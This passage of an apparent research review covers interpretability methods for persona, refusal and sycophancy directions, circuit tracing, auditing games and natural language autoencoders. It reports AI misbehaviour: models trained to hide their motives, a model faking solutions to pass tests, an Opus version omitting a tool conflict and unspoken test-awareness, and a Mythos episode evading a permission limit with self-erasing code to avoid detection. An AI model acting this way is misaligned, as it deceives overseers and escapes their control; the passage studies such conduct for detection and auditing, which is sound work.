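The training intervention also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The rate at which the model gave reckless, in-character advice on its own subject was 90.2% without the intervention and zero with it. This rate and the misalignment rate both rely on the same alignment score, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower both. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removed misalignment specifically or the model's ability to portray any bad character. Asking the model to write dialogue for a villain would help distinguish these possibilities.

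The study has one author and covers one model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that misalignment depended on the fine-tuning method. Training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. According to Nadaf's summary of their work, projecting out a persona direction during training reduced misalignment in both of their tests but didn't eliminate it.

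Steering away from the persona direction during training instead raised misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice, from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Preventative steering does the reverse and steers toward the direction. If fitting the data requires a value of 4 along the persona direction and steering subtracts 6, training has to make the weights produce 10, and the 10 remains once the steering stops. Projection holds the value at zero whatever the weights produce, so producing more doesn't help fit the data.

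### Style modulation heads

*Steering at the Source* looks for the part of the network where these directions arise. Izawa and colleagues studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically defeated character. They located the relevant attention heads in three steps:

1. Extract a persona vector before and after every attention and MLP block, and compare the vectors across layers. The direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant.
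2. Steer the output of each block separately. Only attention output at or next to that layer strongly increased the traits.
3. Within the layer, calculate each head's contribution to the persona vector, and take the dot product of that contribution with the whole layer's vector. The same three heads in each model scored highest for all six personas.

Izawa and colleagues call these "style modulation heads". When a system prompt asked Qwen to adopt a persona, setting the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero sharply reduced the trait, while removing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Because the experiment zeroed heads in several layers together, it doesn't show that the three heads in layer 20 control persona by themselves.

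Steering the three heads changed the persona with less damage to the writing than steering the residual stream. The researchers measured the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence above 80 out of 100. For humour in Qwen, this score was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP, 28.9 when they steered the layer's whole attention output, and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. Each test increased or reduced one persona, and the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions in Llama involved making the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

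General benchmarks would not have revealed much of the damage. For five of the six personas, residual-stream steering changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text no longer made sense. The coherence score is also flawed because it penalizes hallucinations, so a model steered to hallucinate will lose points even if its writing is clear.

The evidence doesn't fully support the name "style modulation heads". The judge gave one score for each trait, and its description of sycophancy combined praise with agreement. If taking out the heads removed only the praise, the sycophancy score could fall while the model still endorsed the user's mistakes. Stable MMLU scores suggest that the model keeps its knowledge without the heads, but they don't show whether it makes the same decisions. Izawa and colleagues themselves conclude that harmful responses involve more than style.

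The heads might also carry the instruction to adopt a persona, since attention moves information from the system prompt to the response. Removing them from a model whose persona comes from fine-tuning rather than a system prompt would test this. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, such heads appeared in several attention layers, so the three-head result may be specific to smaller models.

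### Three checks

When researchers hold the text fixed, differences in wording can't explain the result. To study persona, they can put descriptions of different speakers before the same set of answers, as Nadaf did, and include answers that fit each speaker. Refusal is harder because a complete response can't both refuse and comply, but a refusal and a helpful response can begin with the same words. "I'm sorry" might lead to "I can't help you open that shed" or to "you've lost your key; try removing the hinges." If a direction gives a higher reading at "sorry" when a refusal follows, it is tracking more than the apology. The requests should match as closely as possible, since differences between them could also cause the higher reading.

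To see what a direction does to style, researchers can compare the model's wording with and without steering on requests that it refuses in both cases. They should label evasions separately from refusals, or a switch from evasion to refusal will look like a change of style. This comparison can't show that the direction has no effect on decisions, because steering is unlikely to change the decision on a request that the model firmly refuses. Researchers should therefore also test requests that the model normally answers and some that it refuses about half the time.

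Scoring style and decision separately shows which one changed. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two parts of sycophancy in this way. A response counts as sycophantic agreement if the model repeats a user's false claim when it would otherwise give a different answer. It counts as sycophantic praise if it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. One response can have both labels. For refusal, one scorer could check whether the response provides what the user asked for, while others record its formality and stated reason. Giving the first scorer a plain paraphrase of the response would keep an apology or a stern tone from influencing its judgement.

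If steering changes both scores, researchers can project a separately extracted style direction out of the vector and repeat the test. Nadaf ran a similar test on the model's assistant direction, which had an average cosine of 0.565 with the persona subspace. After he removed the shared part from the subspace, projecting out the rest during fine-tuning still prevented all the misalignment. Removing the style core in the same way would show whether the persona effect depends on the part shared with style.

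## Tracing how components connect

A refusal direction or a persona vector describes a model's state at one layer, but it does not identify the earlier components that produced that state or the later ones that turn it into words. Researchers look for these components by tracing circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

### Activation patching

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the basic method, activation patching, as three runs of the model:

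1. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour. Researchers save all its activations.
2. The corrupt run uses an altered input that lacks whatever triggers the behaviour.
3. The patched run copies one component's activation from one of these runs into the other, and the rest of the model computes as usual.

Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 5 for a request to break into a shed (the clean run) and −5 for a request to paint one (the corrupt run). If copying one attention head's activation from the clean run into the corrupt run raises the log-odds from −5 to −1, that activation restores 40% of the difference.

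Copying a component's clean activations into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient, and copying its corrupt activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can trigger refusal alone, restoring one brings refusal back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. If refusal needs both heads, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting one stops refusal.

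Components pass information to later components by adding to the residual stream, so researchers can also patch a single connection, called an edge. They change what one component contributes to the input of one later component and leave its other contributions unchanged. Models have too many edges to patch one by one, so many studies estimate the effects with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Like latent attribution, EAP-IG multiplies a change in activation by a gradient. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean states, which makes the estimate less dependent on any single point.

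A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the clean–corrupt difference that remains when only the circuit's edges have clean values. Many researchers call a circuit faithful if this share reaches 85%. Its necessity is the share that disappears when only the circuit's edges have corrupt values.

Both numbers depend on which corruption is used. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depends on. There was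 no sign that they carried information about a specific capital, such as Paris.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and whole MLPs are coarse parts, so Anthropic's methods paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which connect features instead. The procedure replaces part of the model with something easier to read:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs with a few active features. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers.
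2. Run the original model on a prompt, and copy its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) into the replacement model as fixed numbers.
3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the replacement model matches the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
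5. Remove the weak nodes and connections, and group features with related meanings.

Fixing the attention patterns and the rescaling steps makes step 4 simple, because only additions and multiplications by constants then lie between one feature's output and the next feature's input. Each input is therefore an exact sum of contributions from earlier features and error nodes. For example, if a "harmful request" feature receives 10, 6 might come from a feature for toxic gas, 3 from features for a user's request and 1 from an error node. Nobody can interpret the error node, so 10% of that input stays unexplained.

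The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a replacement model with 30 million features. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by inhibiting groups of features in the original model. The way these interventions work guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so the researchers give most weight to changes in what the model writes. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

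Grouping and labelling features by hand is slow and leaves room for wishful interpretation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both steps for graphs built from MLP neurons, which need no transcoder. It grouped neurons that responded to the same input tokens and pushed the output in the same direction. One language model then described each group, and another predicted the group's effects from the description. On questions about state capitals, automatic descriptions of what activated a group gave about as accurate predictions as human labels, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For the groups' effects on the output, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65.

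### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses an advertisement

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku would write one for either product alone, but it refused this request because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", so the researchers traced the circuit back from the word "I".

In the graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These feed into features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features that promote the word "I". Other features represent a user addressing an assistant. These and the refusal features inhibit another group of features for warning the user.

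| Features inhibited | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the chemicals | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| User and assistant | An immediate warning against mixing them |

The second result separates knowledge of the danger from the decision to refuse, as research on harmfulness and refusal directions also did. The third result fits the inhibition in the graph, since the warning appeared once the features suppressing it were weaker. But Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual activation, which is a stronger change than removing them, so the experiment can overstate how much the model normally relies on each group of features.

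To look beyond one prompt, the researchers built graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, fed into general features for harmful requests. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about separate harms during pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to a general refusal response.

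Haiku also declines questions it can't answer, and here declining seems to be the default. When asked which sport the fictitious Michael Batkin plays, it responded with an apology. The "can't answer" features behind the apology receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that inhibit the "can't answer" features. Boosting the "known answer" features for Batkin made Haiku name a sport, but boosting "unknown name" features for Jordan did not produce a refusal before the output broke down. Other interventions also needed strengths far above the features' natural activations, so the circuit is probably incomplete.

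These graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which is a particular weakness because a feature may work by changing which tokens a head attends to. In one case, Haiku began to answer a disguised harmful request and then refused. When the researchers inhibited one group of features, Haiku still refused if the attention patterns were frozen, but went on answering if they were allowed to change.

### A refusal feature that changes attention

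A preliminary Anthropic study from November 2025 examined attention directly. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement that the user intended harm came before the question.

The overall score is about what guessing would give. A model that recognised the right answer and consistently withheld it would score close to zero, so disruption seems a likelier explanation than deliberate deception.

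The researchers considered three explanations and rejected two. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, which contradicts the explanation that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as true. The attention heads often attended to the wrong option, which contradicts the explanation that they still select the right answer and a later component reverses it.

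The results fit the third explanation. An attention score compares a query with a key, so it depends on pairs of features, one from each. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer combines with a key feature for the correct answer and raises the score. When the intent is harmful, a query feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" combines with key features for harm and lowers the score. At one typical attention head, this negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The same query feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

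Steering against "refuse and redirect" alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This is better evidence than a fall in refusals would be, because damaging a model is unlikely to make it answer correctly.

The account is incomplete on the key side. If harm features push attention away from the correct option in particular, they should be more active on that option than on the wrong one. Boosting a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the correct option did not reliably help. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. The base model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so later training either created this response or extended an existing mechanism to new situations.

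### The circuits before and after a trait vector

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied trait vectors for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for a reconstruction circuit, which builds the activation's component along the vector, and a transmission circuit, which carries the effect of steering from the vector to the output. For sycophancy, they studied two vectors, one from prompts and one from responses.

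| Vector | Edges that build the component | Faithfulness | Edges that carry steering | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 699 of 260,956 (0.3%) | 98.8% | 8,000 of 194,117 (4.1%) | 87.1% |
| Sycophancy, from prompts | 16,451 of 260,956 (6.3%) | 101.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Sycophancy, from responses | 14,656 of 471,191 (3.1%) | 77.1% | 2,998 of 70,157 (4.3%) | 91.6% |

The 14,656 edges are the largest connected set they tested for the response vector, and even these fell short of 85%.

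The transmission circuits passed strict tests on generated text. Steering lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. Steering through only the 8,000 edges lowered it to 9.4%, while steering through a random set of the same size did not lower it. Blocking the 8,000 edges completely cancelled the effect of steering. The results for sycophancy were similar. Steering through only the 2,998 edges lowered the judge's score to 39.4, almost as far as full steering did (38.7).

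The 699 edges form connected paths from the input to the refusal component. For the recovery test described at the start, the researchers ablated a different set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, whether or not they were connected. Restoring the refusal component then recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal, and restoring the layer's whole activation recovered all of it. Ablating random sets of edges hardly changed the log-odds of refusal. In generated text, ablating the 3,000 edges cut refusals from 93.8% to 20.3%.

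Splitting the search at the vector also gave a smaller circuit. Two circuits joined at the vector's layer, with 10,699 edges in total, reached 85.6% faithfulness. A direct search from input to output reached 71.1% with the same number of edges, and a connected circuit from that search needed 21,605 edges to match the joined circuits' faithfulness. With only the joined circuits intact, the model refused 90.6% of harmful requests, compared with 51.6% with only the equal-sized set of edges from the direct search.

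Sycophancy divided less neatly. Replacing only the response vector's component removed 29.7% of the natural shift, while replacing the layer's complete activation removed 80.8%. The vector alone therefore had a little over a third of the whole layer's effect, and some of the instruction's influence reached the answer without passing through that layer's response activations.

Other edges affected sycophancy but contributed little to the response vector. Ablating 50 edges, chosen by comparing natural instructions, cut the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating random edges cut it to 72.0. The 50 chosen edges rebuilt only 8.7% of the difference along the response vector.

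#### What the corruption leaves out

For refusal, the corrupt run used the same harmful prompt but projected out the refusal direction throughout the model. Suppose an early MLP detects a request about breaking locks and writes a signal along a direction *k*, and a later MLP reads that signal and writes along the refusal direction *r*. If *k* is at right angles to *r* and the early MLP does not depend on *r*, the signal along *k* is the same in both runs. The edge between the two MLPs then can't enter the circuit, even though the refusal depends on it. Using a harmless prompt for the corrupt run instead would change the signal, and the edge could then appear.

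The 699 edges therefore show how the model rebuilds the refusal component after an intervention removes it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that the edges do not show everything the model needs to recognise a harmful request.

In the sycophancy experiments, 16,451 edges were enough when only the component along the prompt vector differed between the runs. When the whole instruction differed, a circuit from the input to the vector's component reached only 82.9% faithfulness, even with 200,000 edges. A circuit from the instruction to the model's preference between answers reached 76.8% with about 100,000.

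Refusal's 699 edges can't be fairly compared with these larger numbers because nobody ran the corresponding natural comparison for refusal. The closest match is 699 edges against 16,451, which still suggests that refusal is more compact, although the two corruptions differ and the study covers only one model.

### Different steering vectors, similar circuits

Steering vectors for the same behaviour can point in quite different directions. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) asked whether such vectors still act through the same later edges. They obtained refusal vectors from a difference in means, from training on example responses, and from training on preferences between responses. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

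In the two models used to compare the methods, the circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large reached less than 10% faithfulness. With the difference in means, tested in three models, 8 to 11% of the edges after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

The random circuits show that these edges matter, but not that they are specific to refusal. The same edges might carry any vector added at that layer, such as one for formality. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives reason to suspect this, because it found that circuits made of whole components used largely the same MLPs across tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. Running the interchange test with a formality vector would show how much of the shared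 circuit is specific to refusal.

Cheng and colleagues also found that steering worked mainly by changing the content that attention heads pass on, with little effect on which tokens they attend to. Freezing all the attention scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by an average of 8.8%, while freezing the content reduced it by 64%.

This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice study, in which a refusal feature worked by changing attention scores. Researchers steer by adding the same vector at every token, which could explain part of the difference. The vector changes all the keys in a similar way, so all of a query's scores shift by about the same amount. A shift common to all the scores doesn't change the attention weights that softmax computes from them. The harm features in the multiple-choice study varied from token to token, so they could redirect attention.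 A circuit that carries steering may therefore lack some of the connections that the unsteered model uses to refuse.

### Refusal and disclosures of suicidal thoughts

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually looking for support, and a refusal can leave them without it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such refusals use the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests. They extracted a refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions, none about suicide or self-harm, and applied it to social media posts.

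The direction predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B across three collections of posts. Removing the direction reduced the rate of explicit refusals to at most 0.7% in both models, while removing a random direction changed the rate only slightly.

A judge model checked the responses for 29 problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Removing the direction increased the share of responses with at least one problem in five of six comparisons, and the models mentioned the risk of suicide less often in all six. The table shows results for the Reddit posts. The researchers chose these posts so that the model had originally refused about half of them, which means the rates do not describe ordinary use.

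| Condition | Phi-4-mini: any refusal | Phi-4-mini: problem found | Llama-3.1-8B: any refusal | Llama-3.1-8B: problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
| Clinicians' guidance in the prompt | 1.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The guidance, written with clinicians' help and accompanied by labels describing each post, lowered both refusals and problems. It also reduced how far the activations extended along the refusal direction. To test whether this reduction explained the improvement, Goel and colleagues kept the guidance but reversed the reduction. In Phi-4-mini, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the share of responses with problems rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. The guidance must therefore improve the responses mostly in other ways. In Llama, reversing the reduction did not restore refusals,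 and random shifts of equal size had effects similar to the guidance's own shift, so there is little evidence that the direction explains the guidance's effect on refusals in that model.

The researchers also drew attribution graphs for 20 responses that did not address the disclosure enough. In one model, features for suicide risk activated features for crisis services, while separate features gave the response the form of a supportive letter. The graphs come from three models smaller than those used in the interventions, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. Still, the graphs suggest that recognising the risk and composing a helpful reply may depend on different components, which would explain why removing refusal was not enough.

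### Can several circuits explain one behaviour?

The most basic objection to circuit tracing is that a successful circuit may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

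On average, each circuit also had 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. For example, XOR can mean "at least one, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the right answer for every input, but they imply different intermediate steps. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, but preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

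Yavuz found a related effect in three small language models, though they are very different from these networks. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's uncle, Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. When replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

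This need not mean that the models had two separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. If the right answer leads by 2 and each of the 12 neurons shifts the balance by a little more than 0.5, any four of them will change the answer, so the group can be split into three separate sets that each do so. Separate subsets were indeed more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases with a small lead and 4 of 13 with a large one, but chose the cut-off between small and large after seeing some of the data.

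#### Do different circuits compute different things?

One reply is that circuits can differ in their edges while doing the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect real differences in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules.

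They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The reply leaves the question open for other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a functional test on its own alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits amount to the same explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the difficult case as two circuits that both preserve the model's performance on a task but share few edges.

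Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. Whether another circuit would have worked may not matter to someone who wants to reduce sycophancy, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who removes one circuit and concludes that the behaviour is gone, because a second circuit could still produce it.

The necessity score gives some protection against that mistake. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked alone, without testing whether the network still worked when that circuit was disabled. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested both. Corrupting their 699 edges removed 93.9% of the refusal component. If a second circuit that shared none of those edges could rebuild the component by itself, most of the component should have remained, unless the remaining edges interfered. A fully separate circuit is therefore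 unlikely under the corruption they used, but there could still be circuits that share some of the 699 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search on different samples of prompts and keeping the edges that recur, which would show which of the 699 are stable.

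## Testing decomposition on models with known hidden behaviour

A circuit or feature found in an ordinary model is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In an auditing game, researchers know the answer because they train a concealed trait into a model. They then give the model to investigators who don't know what the trait is. Some investigators can read or change the model's activations, while others can only converse with it. If the first group identifies the trait more often, the internal tools helped them find something that questioning missed.

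Much of this work starts from a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025, in which investigators had to find the motive behind a model's odd habits. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, and its motive was to please the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reused this variant, describes how it was trained. The Haiku variant first trained on invented research documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. Three of four human teams detected the motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

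SAEs were among the teams' tools, but the teams' success doesn't prove that SAE features reveal motives. When AI agents later played the same game, they succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE was a complicated way to search the training data.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

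Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by training 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B. Some concern persona, such as flattering users or deferring to them when they are wrong. One is close to style (the model becomes more upbeat as a conversation goes on), and one resembles refusal (it withholds information from users who might harm animals). Each behaviour has four versions, because the model learned it from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then learned not to confess by one of two methods. The milder method trains the model to imitate evasive answers, while the stricter one also penalises confessions.

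The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
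| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, success rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% with the five internal tools. The published figures imply an average of about 51% when honesty steering is excluded. Text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models, perhaps because it prompts a model to reproduce the kind of document it trained on. On models with the stricter training, internal tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. For the models in this group that had learned from conversations, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

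The comparison was uneven because the helper model could write new prompts to follow up a suspicion, while the SAE features came from 50 general prompts fixed in advance. Those prompts may not activate the features for a behaviour that appears only in discussions of a particular law.

SAEs helped in some cases. When the agent investigated a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. The comparison did not include a partly random dictionary, the control that Korznikov and colleagues recommend, so it is unclear how much of this gain required a fully trained one.

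Often the agent had the evidence but misread it. For the increasingly peppy model, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but agents took it for sycophancy, mistaking a style for a persona. In another case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and never discovered that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

### Describing an activation in words

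Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with a written description. An NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

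As with SAEs, the error is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and researchers report the explained variance as a score (1 is perfect). Before this training starts, they train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Without the initial training on summaries, some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose.

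Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the 2025 reward-model game, using a Claude agent that investigated without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the model's hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without one found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other internal tools. When agents could search the pretraining documents, searching alone worked well and adding an NLA did not help.

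The result depended on the choice of layer, which a real auditor would find difficult. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs from a later layer included individual habits but not the motive. The verbaliser was also a copy of the altered model, so the motive in its output may have come from the invented documents stored in its own weights rather than from the activation. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku would help distinguish these explanations.

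### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to study an early version that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as though the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

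In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

NLA descriptions also suggested that Opus suspected it was being tested more often than it said so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of them indicated this suspicion. This happened on 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The 50-token rule makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. If each description had an independent 1 in 200 chance of wrongly indicating suspicion, about 22% of transcripts would be counted even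 if Opus never suspected a test. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than this, although they could be more frequent on test-like text. Steering Opus towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the measure in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much the case studies needed an NLA. They report that Opus, given only a description of the behaviour, could guess the cause in all four case studies they examined, including the language switching and the calculator.

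### How an invented description can score well

Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first number represents Korean royal history and the second a particular king. A description that gets the subject right but names the wrong king might lead to a reconstruction of (10, −1). The squared error is 4 and the original's squared length is 101, so the reconstruction captures 96% of it. A description that names no king might give (10, 0) and capture 99%, so naming the wrong king lowers the score by only about three percentage points.

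In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured this on a published NLA for a Qwen model by changing one specific claim at a time. The descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim noticeably affected the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that matter, since it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Correcting for that rate would raise the figure to only about 7%.

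The verbaliser and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which a false statement reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks where the content of every activation was known. When a separately trained reconstructor was given the same descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

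Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in Claude's NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the scores. But a false statement stays false when paraphrased, so a code built on false content could survive this test. Their other checks are more reassuring, because deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Both results are averages, so they can't establish whether a particular claim is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

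Better reconstruction doesn't always make a natural language autoencoder (NLA) more useful for auditing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every measure improved over the first 100 training steps in tests on Qwen3-8B. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA became worse at revealing the period of a book or a method for solving a maths problem. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a final 50 steps made its descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

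*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) limited the growth of invented claims in another way, with a reconstructor that models the whole range of activations a description could fit. Both studies check claims against the text the model was reading, which can't be done for claims about the model's motives.

### Emotion vectors and concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

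Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a chapter on the model's internals that covers destructive actions, attempts to hide wrongdoing and unspoken awareness of being tested. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, compares the tools Anthropic used: SAE features, written descriptions of activations, and emotion vectors. The emotion vectors are 171 directions extracted from stories about people feeling particular emotions.

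In one episode, the model got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, and a written description called the erasure "cleanup to avoid detection". The card reports no emotion vector readings for this episode, and it reports only those readings for episodes in which the model failed repeatedly and then cheated. Activation of the "desperation" vector rose during the failures and fell once the model had found a shortcut.

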